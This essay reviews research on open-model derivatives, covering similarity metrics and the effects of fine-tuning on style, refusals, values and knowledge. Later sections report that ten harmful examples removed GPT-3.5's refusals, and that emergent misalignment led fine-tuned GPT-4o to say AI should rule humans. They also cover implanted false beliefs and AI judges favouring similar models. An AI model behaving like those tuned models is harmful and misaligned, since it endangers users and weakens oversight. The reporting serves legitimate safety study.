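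Fine-tuning open models is also a substantial commercial market. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, reports that Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Customers who use such a service for their own products don't need to publish the results on Hugging Face, so the models that businesses pay most to adapt could be largely missing from the public family trees.

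Companies might be less open about which base model they used if they could owe its developer money. Moonshot claims a share of revenue under its licence for Kimi K3, and TNW reports that Alibaba wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models.

### Weighting derivatives by use

A count of derivatives gives a forgotten experiment the same weight as a product with a million users. To find out how much people actually rely on each base, researchers would need to weight its derivatives by use. If u_d is the use of model d, for example the number of words it generates in a month, the share of base b is

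S_b = (sum of u_d over b and all its derivatives) / (sum of u_d over all models).

A base model's share of derivatives can differ greatly from its share of users. Suppose base A has 90 derivatives with 10 users each, and base B has 10 derivatives with 10,000 users each. A then has 90% of the derivatives but about 1% of the users.

None of the studies above calculates this share. *Economies of Open Intelligence* comes closest by crediting downloads of derivatives to the original developer, but it still measures downloads.

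Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, suggest that weighting by use could change the ranking. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 generated up to 75.6% of the open-model text on the service in June 2025, when Qwen was already the most popular base for new derivatives. By January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi had 27.2%, because of a model Xiaomi had released the month before. Llama's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Lambert and Brand say that all the usage data they found show similar trends to downloads. This is true of the move from American to Chinese models, but much less so of the ranking of individual developers.

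OpenRouter's figures are a poor substitute for data on use as a whole. The historical data cover only the ten most used open models each month, which excludes almost all derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also warns that OpenRouter has a limited range of users and is skewed towards models that people can't easily get elsewhere. A proper estimate would require usage records from cloud providers and app developers, and the name of the base model behind each product.

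## How to measure whether two models behave alike

Researchers can compare models' outputs on the same inputs in several ways, and whether two models look alike can depend on the measure used. Most measures also rely on a null model, an assumption about how often independent models would agree.

### Failing the same cases

The homogenization ratio of Bommasani and colleagues compares the actual share of people whom every system fails with the expected share. If Fᵢ is 1 when system i fails a person and 0 otherwise, the ratio for k systems is

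H = Pr(F₁ = 1 and … and F_k = 1) / [Pr(F₁ = 1) × … × Pr(F_k = 1)].

Suppose two models each fail on 10% of cases, and both fail on 4% of cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, so H = 0.04 / 0.01 = 4. A value of 1 means that the models fail together as often as chance predicts, and 0 means that they never fail on the same case.

The ratio makes it hard to compare accurate models with inaccurate ones. Two copies of the same model always fail together, so if the model fails on a fraction f of cases, H = f / f² = 1/f. Identical models score 100 if they fail on 1% of cases but only 2 if they fail on half.

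H also does not depend on which wrong answers the models give. Two chatbots that misdiagnose the same patient count as failing together even if they name different diseases. Counting failures this way is reasonable for measuring who is harmed, but the same wrong diagnosis would be a better sign that the models have a common origin.

Bommasani and colleagues also define a version for groups, which uses each group's failure rate instead of individual results. It works even when the systems serve different people, such as job applicants in different states. Researchers can weight the groups by size, weight them equally or look only at the worst-off group. This version can't show whether the systems fail the same individuals, because two systems that each fail 20% of a group produce the same result whether they fail the same members or different ones.

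### Giving the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests show which mistake a model made. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses only the questions that both models got wrong, and measures

q = Pr(A₁ = A₂ | A₁ and A₂ are both wrong),

where A₁ and A₂ are the options they chose. It leaves out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. If a question has K options and both models choose at random among the wrong ones, they agree with probability 1/(K − 1). The average is one third in one of the paper's datasets, where every question has four options, and 12.7% in another, where most have ten.

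Wrong options are rarely equally plausible, though. If a question has one plausible wrong answer and two absurd ones, even unrelated models will give the same wrong answer much more than a third of the time when both are wrong. The measure also doesn't account for how often both models fail, so a pair that shares one mistake in a thousand questions can score 100%.

For ratings of job applicants, the paper instead subtracts a human's rating from each model's rating and correlates the differences. This measure has the same flaw as Spiro's forecasting study, because both differences contain the same human rating.

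Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from error consistency, which other researchers designed for comparing image classifiers with people. The formula is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the share expected by chance is

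c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

The two models in the example above are both right on 84% of cases and both wrong on 4%, so c_obs is 0.88. The agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, which gives k = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33. Unlike H, k is 1 for identical models whether they fail often or rarely.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. If two models get the same half of the questions right and always choose different wrong answers to the rest, they score the maximum of 1. It also does not account for confidence, so if one model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, that counts as full disagreement.

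Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It uses the same formula as error consistency but defines both parts differently. If the models give option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), their observed agreement on a question is

Σ p₁(o) p₂(o),

summed over the options. This is the chance that they would choose the same option if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities. The researchers average it over all the questions to get c_obs. The agreement expected by chance is

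c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1/(K − 1)),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can assign 1 to the option it chose and 0 to the others.

The table compares the measures on three invented pairs of models. Every model is 90% accurate and every question has four options.

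| | Both fail on 4%, same wrong answers | Both fail on 4%, different wrong answers | Both fail on 1%, same wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization ratio | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Error consistency | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CAPA | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Only CAPA distinguishes all three pairs, but it gives odd results for unsure models. If a model assigns a 50% probability to both yes and no on every question, two copies of it score 0, because answers drawn at random would agree only half the time.

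One of Goel and colleagues' examples has a similar problem. They rightly say that two models with probabilities of 49% and 51% for the same answer are nearly identical, while two with 99% and 51% differ greatly in confidence. Yet the observed agreement is 0.4998 for the first pair and 0.5098 for the second, so CAPA scores the nearly identical pair as very slightly less alike. CAPA also assumes that each wrong option is equally likely to be chosen.

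### What Goel and colleagues found with CAPA

Researchers often use one AI model to judge another's answers, and Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, as measured by CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, but after adjusting for it the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

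Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. An AI judge from the same family as the derivatives is therefore a poor choice for comparing them with other models.

Differences between models can also be useful for training. In a second experiment, smaller models labelled the data used to train larger ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when the two were less alike at the start. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy.

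Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

### Comparing free text

Most everyday questions don't come with a list of possible answers, so researchers compare the texts of the models' answers. Jiang and colleagues used the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed that answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ.

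An average similarity also hides how the answers are distributed. A set in which most answers share one idea and a few have others can have the same average as a set of slight rewordings. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had a language model record what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. If sᵢ is the share of comparison i, the effective number of comparisons is

N = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ).

N is 2 when two metaphors are equally common. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85% used a river and N was 1.86, so the models were repetitive.

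Embeddings and counts of ideas can also give different results when used to measure whether answers have become more diverse. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the embeddings (roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary) rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The extra variety may have been mostly in the wording, although many of the new answers were also hard for the labelling model to classify.

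Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compare texts by using a file-compression program. Such programs save space by exploiting repetition, so two texts with phrases in common take up less space together than separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the normalised compression distance is

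NCD = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

For example, if the texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 650 together, the distance is (650 − 400) / 500 = 0.5. If they have nothing in common, they compress to about 900 bytes together and the distance is about 1. For identical texts, the distance is close to 0.

Texts can also be close by this measure because they use the same letters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each answer 20 times, measured the distances between the shuffled versions, and used these to predict the real distances. Their final measure is the real distance minus the predicted one. This correction can separate pairs with nearly equal raw distances. The raw distance was 0.675 between a Granite and a Hermes model and 0.678 between GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, but the first pair was closer than predicted (−0.047) and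 the second further apart (+0.013).

Tieman and Markou call the result a measure of diversity in the "generative process", but acknowledge that it doesn't show how a model works internally. It reflects patterns in the text, including habits of wording and layout, and its rankings of model pairs mostly match those from embeddings (a correlation of 0.79). They report that it modestly predicts shared mistakes.

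Comparing answers by embeddings or compression doesn't show whether they are correct. Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. One replies, "No, taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of serious bleeding." The other replies, "Yes, taking ibuprofen with warfarin does not increase the risk of serious bleeding." The replies share nearly all their words, so their compression distance would be low and their cosine similarity probably high. But only the first answer is correct, so a measure based on correctness would count the chatbots as disagreeing. A third chatbot that replied "Sure, go ahead" would make the same mistake as the second in different words.

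### Hard questions and shared mistakes

Two models can also fail together because some cases are hard. Suppose a quarter of all cases are hard, and each of two models independently fails 40% of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each then fails 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% of all cases, and both fail on 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 4%. The homogenization ratio is 4, as in the first example, even though the models have nothing in common except the cases they face.

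*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* examined how much difficulty affects the measures in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and in Goel and colleagues' paper. One of its three researchers, Nikhil Garg, also co-wrote the first of these, so he was partly re-examining his own work. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. Their null model is

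Pr(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution function, turns the result into a probability. Under the null model, once these values are fixed, each model's answers are independent of the other models' answers.

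The next step is to compare the predictions with what happened. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p̂ is the predicted probability, the residual is

R = Y − p̂.

The researchers subtracted each model's average residual from its residuals and correlated the results for every pair of models. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail on the same questions more often than their abilities and the questions' difficulty predict.

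They applied this to two sets of test results. One has 72 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and the other has 451 mostly open-weight models and 11,994 harder questions from Hugging Face. They treated each answer option as a separate item to track which wrong answers models chose.

The models being compared looked strongly alike under the earlier papers' null models, and also under a version of the new null model that left out difficulty. Adding difficulty shrank the correlations substantially in both datasets, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Treating each whole question as one item gave much the same results.

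This doesn't contradict Goel and colleagues' finding about difficulty, because they checked only whether difficulty explained why more accurate models are more alike. Difficulty could have little effect on that trend and still account for much of the agreement among models in general.

Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on the purpose. If ten chatbots misdiagnose the same patients, those patients can't get a correct diagnosis by switching among them, however hard their cases are. The unadjusted ratio is the right measure of that harm. But if the aim is to learn whether a different base model would help, the adjustment matters, because changing the base won't do much for cases that nearly every model gets wrong.

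### Why similar models can look independent

The adjustment creates a new problem because researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models in a study make the same mistake, the question looks hard.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* demonstrates this with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of them are random forests, which combine many decision trees and are likely to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed only the random forests, they found hardly any excess correlation. Excess correlation appeared when they added two other types of model, and then 25 artificial models whose successes were random. The random forests' predictions had not changed, but comparing them with the other models made it possible to see which cases were hard only for random forests.

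The same thing happened with language models. OpenAI's models looked unrelated when analysed alone, and more alike as the researchers added models from other companies. In the smaller groups, the analysis classed many questions as extremely easy or extremely hard.

A study that compares only derivatives of the same base can make them look independent. Suppose ten such derivatives all fail the same 100 of 1,000 questions and get the rest right. A simple null model that gives each question one difficulty would fit the 100 questions as impossible and the other 900 as trivial. It would then predict every answer correctly, leaving no residuals and so no excess agreement. If each derivative also made a few random mistakes of its own, only those unrelated mistakes would be left to compare.

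Suppose we add ten unrelated models that each fail a random 10% of the questions. All 20 models are equally accurate overall, so the null model gives them the same ability. On the 100 questions that the siblings fail, about nine of the 20 models now answer correctly, so the estimated chance of success rises from 0 to 45%. All ten siblings fall below this estimate on the same questions, and their residuals are now perfectly correlated.

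The researchers also proved that more varied models and questions make the estimates of ability and difficulty more reliable. The possible error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√h, where h measures the variety in whichever direction the models or questions vary least.

They suggest that the 72 models on HELM may be too similar to reveal shared mistakes because they are all closed. But elsewhere they describe HELM as including open-weight models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* lists Meta's Llama models on the leaderboard. The models may still be too similar for some other reason.

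### How a null model can explain away any agreement

Adjusting for more factors doesn't solve the problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* proves that for any pattern of agreement, there is a null model under which the models look independent.

The proof is simple. Take the two models that each fail 10% of cases and fail together on 4%, and sort the cases into four types:

| Type of case | Share of cases |
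|---|---|
| Both models right | 84% |
| Only the first model wrong | 6% |
| Only the second model wrong | 6% |
| Both models wrong | 4% |

Within each type, both results are certain, so knowing one model's result doesn't help predict the other's. The models' results are therefore independent once the type of case is known, and a null model with these four types reproduces the data exactly. With m models, 2ᵐ types are always enough to do this, but they don't explain the results because they only restate them.

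The same problem is milder in less extreme null models. As the researchers increased the number of separate abilities in their models from one to as many as 64, the unexplained correlations shrank towards zero.

A null model can hide the effect of a real shared origin. When the null model gave each model two abilities, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters. These broadly matched the models' developers and families rather than strengths in different subjects. The researchers concluded that the second ability was probably capturing common origins, and that the dataset does contain some monoculture. In a study of derivatives, a second ability could make descent from a particular base look like skill at certain questions, which would hide the effect the study is meant to measure.

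### What a sound comparison needs

A study of derivatives needs to include unrelated models as well as models built on the same base, so that researchers can distinguish questions that are hard in general from questions that only one family gets wrong. The unrelated models should be about as accurate as the derivatives, because accuracy affects how much models agree. They should also come from several developers, because models from one other family could share their own mistakes.

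Researchers also need to state their null model and justify what it accounts for. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* recommends choosing reasonable null models on theoretical grounds, repeating the analysis with each, and investigating any differences in the results. For derivatives, it makes sense to adjust for ability and difficulty but not for the base model, since the study is trying to measure the base model's effect.

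Researchers need repeated samples because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, two of its answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Two different models that also agree 58% of the time may be as alike as two copies of the same model. Researchers can check this by measuring how often each model's own answers match.

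Tieman and Markou's measure of shared mistakes uses both repeated samples and a null model that takes account of tempting wrong answers. Each model answers every question five times, which gives up to 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Among pairs in which at least one answer is wrong, the researchers calculate the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, the share they expect by chance is

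E = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂),

where h (unrelated to the h above) is how often two wrong answers from the other models in the study match. They then adjust the observed share for chance with the same formula as error consistency.

For two models that each fail 10% of the time, the fraction is 0.01 / 0.19, or 5.3%. If half of the other models' wrong answers match, E is 2.6%. In the first column of the earlier table, both models give the same wrong answer on 4% of questions, and at least one is wrong on 16%. The observed share is therefore 25%, and the adjusted score is 0.23. This measure corrects for tempting wrong answers, but hard questions can still raise the score because the measure uses overall error rates. It also needs a varied set of other models. If most of them were siblings of the pair, h would be high and the pair's shared mistakes would look ordinary.

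All the models also need to receive the same prompts, with the same instructions and settings. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write like a poet, the spread of answers changed so much that a comparison between models given different instructions could easily reflect the instructions rather than the models. Repeating a comparison later can be difficult with closed models, because providers may withdraw them. Providers had withdrawn two of the 15 models by the time Schaeffer and colleagues tested a slightly different wording. Researchers who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep the exact version they tested.

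## How far fine-tuning moves a model away from its base

Fine-tuning can transform one part of a model's behaviour and leave most of the rest unchanged. Ten training examples can be enough to remove a chatbot's refusals. Its most common metaphor for time, however, may stay the same even after training on a thousand examples. Fine-tuning sometimes also changes behaviour that the training data did not cover. No single measure can describe how far a derivative has moved from its base, so it makes sense to assess style, refusals, values and knowledge separately.

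Most of the evidence comes from comparing pretrained models with the chat models that companies made from them, or from small models that researchers trained for experiments. Much less comes from the derivatives people upload to Hugging Face.

### From pretrained model to chat model

Fortier and colleagues wanted to know whether post-training makes a model's answers repetitive or only brings out a habit the pretrained model already had. They used two openly documented sets of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 (which starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1), because the developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. Each copy answered each of the 100 open-ended prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt.

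| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers are already very similar after supervised fine-tuning and that later stages add only modestly to this. This fits OLMo but not Tülu, whose similarity scores rose by 0.09 to 0.10 during preference training. Even answers with different ideas score about 0.7, so the smaller Tülu model may hardly have repeated its ideas after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training may have caused most of the repetition.

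The later stages barely changed which prompts produce repetitive answers. The rank correlation of the prompts' scores from one stage to the next ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. The paper also prints one metaphor about time from each of the four models at each of the three stages, and all twelve compare time to a river.

This comparison leaves out the pretrained models, which can't reliably answer requests, so it doesn't show how much supervised fine-tuning changed them. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models on four tasks, with 100 prompts per task and 100 answers per prompt.

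Their measures start from how unsure a model is about its next step. If it gives probability q(z) to each possible next token z, including the option of stopping, its uncertainty is

H = −Σ q(z) ln q(z).

The exponential of the average H per token in an answer is roughly the branching factor, the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. The sum of H over the whole answer is the total uncertainty, which also depends on the answer's length.

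| | Branching factor, pretrained | Branching factor, instruction-tuned | Total uncertainty, pretrained | Total uncertainty, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 1.23 | 1.16 | 56 | 41 |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.31 | 1.51 | 458 | 108 |
| Maths, Gemma-3-12B | 4.98 | 1.15 | 487 | 57 |
| Stories, Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 445 | 454 |
| Stories, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,320 | 471 |
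| Stories, Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

The branching factor fell after fine-tuning in all twelve combinations of model and task, by between 6% and 82%. But the total uncertainty of Gemma's stories rose by 29%. The tuned Gemma has fewer options at each word but writes much longer stories, whereas the pretrained model often treats the request as a short passage to complete. In Cheng and colleagues' regression, the link between uncertainty per token and how much the answers differed in meaning was about three times as strong in the tuned models.

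Qwen barely changed on maths because its pretrained version was already almost as predictable as a chat model. Fortier and colleagues noticed something similar with metaphors, and suggest that Qwen3's pretraining data may have contained more text in the style of instructions and answers. If so, a small distance between a pretrained Qwen model and its chat version does not show that post-training has little effect, because some of that effect may already have come from pretraining.

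### Teaching a model a new metaphor

To see what fine-tuning can add, Fortier and colleagues tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B themselves. They used 950 general examples of requests and good answers from LIMA, a public dataset, plus 30 metaphors that taught the model the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, the topics they planned to test. They then asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors about each topic.

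For four of the topics, the model tended to reuse the same image for each, though its fine-tuning data contained no examples of those topics. It compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope were more varied.

Next, they repeated the training with one extra metaphor per topic. In separate runs, the extra metaphor used the model's most common image, its second or sixth most common, or a food that had never appeared in its output. One food example began, "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon".

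| Image in the extra example | Share of answers that used it afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common | 1–12% |
| A food | None took hold |

The researchers tested the version of the model from the fourteenth pass through the data, using the same request that appeared in the training example. The model had therefore seen the sandwich metaphor 14 times in response to this request, but it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The result doesn't depend on LoRA, because food imagery appeared in none of the answers when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

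The resistance was not hard to overcome, though. The model learned the sandwich metaphor when the researchers put five to seven copies of it in the training data, less than 1% of the roughly 990 examples. A developer can therefore train in a particular answer with only a few examples, at least on the one topic the researchers tested.

The food examples could also reduce convergence. When all the weights were trained on an example that compared nostalgia to a cupcake, photographs fell from 79% of the model's nostalgia metaphors to 32%, though the model did not start using the cupcake comparison. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This summary leaves out the cases in which fine-tuning reduced convergence.

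These experiments are a good guide to light fine-tuning. If a company trains a model on a thousand examples of its own customer service, the model will probably keep the base's preferences on everything those examples don't cover. If two companies do this with the same base, their products will then differ on questions about each company's business but behave similarly on most others.

These studies provide much less evidence about heavy retraining. Commercial post-training uses far more data than LIMA. Fortier and colleagues tested only one model of modest size and one kind of request, and they did not test what happens when the whole mix of examples changes.

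### How much depends on the assistant's role

Fortier and colleagues then tested pretrained models without any fine-tuning. When they gave Llama a plain opening to complete, such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it produced images as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, it produced a river in 87% of completions. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 produced a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

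Showing the model other metaphors first also changed its answers. After three well-known metaphors, 99% of its answers compared time to a river or a thief, but after three less conventional ones, only 29% did. A pretrained model seems to have several sets of preferences, and the context determines which one appears.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, tested 14 post-trained models with and without the chat template, the set of markers that chat software normally adds to separate the user's words from the assistant's. With the template, the models' metaphors for time were mostly rivers and weavers. Without it, the same models also wrote about mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows, so post-training had not erased the wider range of metaphors.

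I think the two tests together are better evidence than either one alone. Pretrained models become repetitive when they write as an assistant, and finished chat models become more varied without the usual cue to write as one. Much of the sameness seems to come from the assistant role. A developer who fine-tunes a base model to write as a novelist may get variety that chat derivatives of the same base lack.

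Still, fine-tuning does more than reveal what was already there. With the friendly opening, the pretrained Llama most often compared nostalgia to a time machine, language to a bridge and hope to a light. After light fine-tuning, the most common comparisons were to a photograph, a map and a compass. Only the river and the shadow stayed the same. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the requests.

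### Style

Style changes easily, and not only through training. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of texts by British writers, such as news reports, academic prose and fiction, and had them continue. They scored the results on six dimensions from linguistics, such as how narrative or how abstract a text is. On each dimension, a model's shift is

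b = (average difference between the real continuation and the model's) / (standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts).

Dividing by the standard error is necessary because people don't keep a perfectly constant style either.

The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B imitated the English texts best. Overall, its imitations were about as close to the originals as the originals' second halves were to their first halves. Meta's instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts, and its imitations of them scored nearly the same on two of the dimensions, whatever the original was like. In a similar comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5, the chat version changed fiction the most and kept press and academic writing fairly stable. A study that tested derivatives only on factual prose could therefore miss much of the change.

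A long prompt had a large effect too. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the full instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5 with short instructions, even though the weights had not changed. A difference in tone between two derivatives is therefore poor evidence that they differ in anything else, because a prompt could have produced it.

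The study is a draft, and its results for a second language, Czech, are less encouraging for pretrained models. Neither version of Llama could produce usable Czech text.

### Refusals

Refusals are among the easiest behaviours to remove. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with almost any harmful request. They also found that harmless training data could weaken the refusals of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, though less. A developer who fine-tunes a model only to make it more helpful may therefore also weaken its refusals.

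In a larger commercial example, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1, in February 2025. DeepSeek-R1 tends to avoid questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or to answer them with the Chinese government's position, and Perplexity trained R1 1776 to answer such questions. Perplexity reported that the new model did so and kept R1's ability in maths and reasoning. If that is right, even a deliberate and fairly expensive effort changed one kind of behaviour and left most others unchanged.

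Perplexity ran those tests itself. Rager and colleagues (2025) independently tested a 70-billion-parameter model from the same project, using an automated search for forbidden topics. They could not bring back the censorship in that model, but a quantized copy gave refusals that followed the Chinese government's line. The retraining may have suppressed the old behaviour without removing it, so that a slight change to the weights brought some of it back.

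### Values and emergent misalignment

Attempts to change a model's values have had moderate success, as with Agarwal and colleagues' country-specific Llama models. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally change a model's values a great deal.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't disclose. When asked about unrelated matters, the tuned model sometimes said that AI should rule over humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions chosen to elicit them. They called the effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, so the insecure code alone wasn't the cause. Open models, including one from the Qwen family, showed the effect more weakly.

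Turner and colleagues (2025) later produced it with other training data: bad medical advice, encouragement of dangerous sports and risky financial advice. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied six of the resulting models, three built on Llama 3.1 8B and three on Qwen2.5 7B.

Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that fine-tuning can change behaviour the examples don't cover, but much weaker evidence that it makes derivatives diverse. Training sets about medicine, sport and money have little in common, but all pushed models towards the same broad kind of bad behaviour. Derivatives with quite different purposes could therefore move away from their base in the same direction.

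This is hard to reconcile with the sandwich metaphor unless the amount and consistency of the data matter a great deal. Fortier and colleagues added one odd example to a thousand ordinary ones, while Betley and colleagues used thousands of examples with the same fault. We can't tell from either result how common large changes are among ordinary derivatives, whose training data usually fall between these two cases.

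### Knowledge, and traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning can give a model false beliefs. Minder and colleagues examined 33 test models, 20 of which had been trained on artificial documents that repeated invented facts, including bad instructions for baking cakes. Some of these training sets contained 40,000 documents.

Minder and colleagues were looking for traces of such training inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, or activations, for every token. They fed the same random web pages to each fine-tuned model and to the model it came from, and calculated

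δ = h_tuned − h_original,

where h is the activations in the middle layer. They averaged this difference over 10,000 pages for each of the first five tokens. If fine-tuning affected only text about its own subject, the average should contain nothing recognisable, because the pages had nothing to do with the training data.

The differences were easy to interpret. When the researchers translated them into words, between 20% and 80% of the words were relevant to the training data, depending on the model. They also added the difference to the activations of a model trained on the cake documents and asked it for a joke about a barista. The model wrote about a scientific method of baking.

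An AI agent based on GPT-5 then guessed what each model had learned. With this information and five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. Without the information, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Narrow fine-tuning affects how a model processes almost everything, but much of the effect doesn't show in its normal answers, so people who compare derivatives by their outputs can miss it. A capable agent that asked a model fifty well-chosen questions usually couldn't tell what the model's training had been about, and a standard set of test prompts would probably reveal less.

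The traces arise partly because the training data lacks variety. Every example in the cake dataset is about baking, so the model can do better on all of them by favouring baking in every context. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject, although in a small Llama model the mixture also weakened the false beliefs themselves. General chat training left little or no trace, and training for a particular field left a fainter trace than the narrow datasets did.

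Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly trained test models as typical of fine-tuning. The warning also applies to emergent misalignment, because its discoverers used the same kind of narrow data. A hobbyist who trains a model on one small dataset may well get strong side effects, while a company that mixes many kinds of data probably gets fewer.

None of these experiments tested whether fine-tuning corrects a base model's errors. In Fortier and colleagues' results, the favourite metaphors lay outside the new training data and survived fine-tuning, which gives some reason to expect that errors outside the new data would survive too.

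### Likeness within developers' families

If post-training changes models little, models from one developer should be recognisable even when the prompt gives no topic. Kwon and Zou tested this with 16 official models from the gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. They gave each model short, topic-free openings, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and collected 16,000 continuations from each. Another model labelled every text by topic.

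The texts differed clearly between model families. More than half of the texts from the gpt-oss models were about programming or mathematics. Llama wrote more about literature, DeepSeek wrote about religion more often than the others, and Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions.

To compare two models, Kwon and Zou used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of shares differ. If P and Q are the shares of each topic in the two models' texts and M is their average, it is

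JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

and the similarity is 1 − JS. Suppose one model writes only about programming and another divides its texts equally between programming and literature. Their similarity is 0.69.

The similarity was 0.94 between gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, and 0.93 between the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B. These scores are about as high as a whole family's similarity to itself, which was about 0.92 to 0.95 when the researchers gave it two different halves of their prompts. By this measure, the two gpt-oss models are practically the same.

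But the two gpt-oss models are different sizes, so one can't be a fine-tuned copy of the other. Their similarity must come from something else they share, such as training data or methods. The two Qwen models are the same size, so they are a better example of what stays the same when post-training differs. The exception was DeepSeek, whose V3 and V3.1 were not especially alike, even though it made V3.1 by training V3's pretrained weights further. Shared weights are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two models to choose the same topics.

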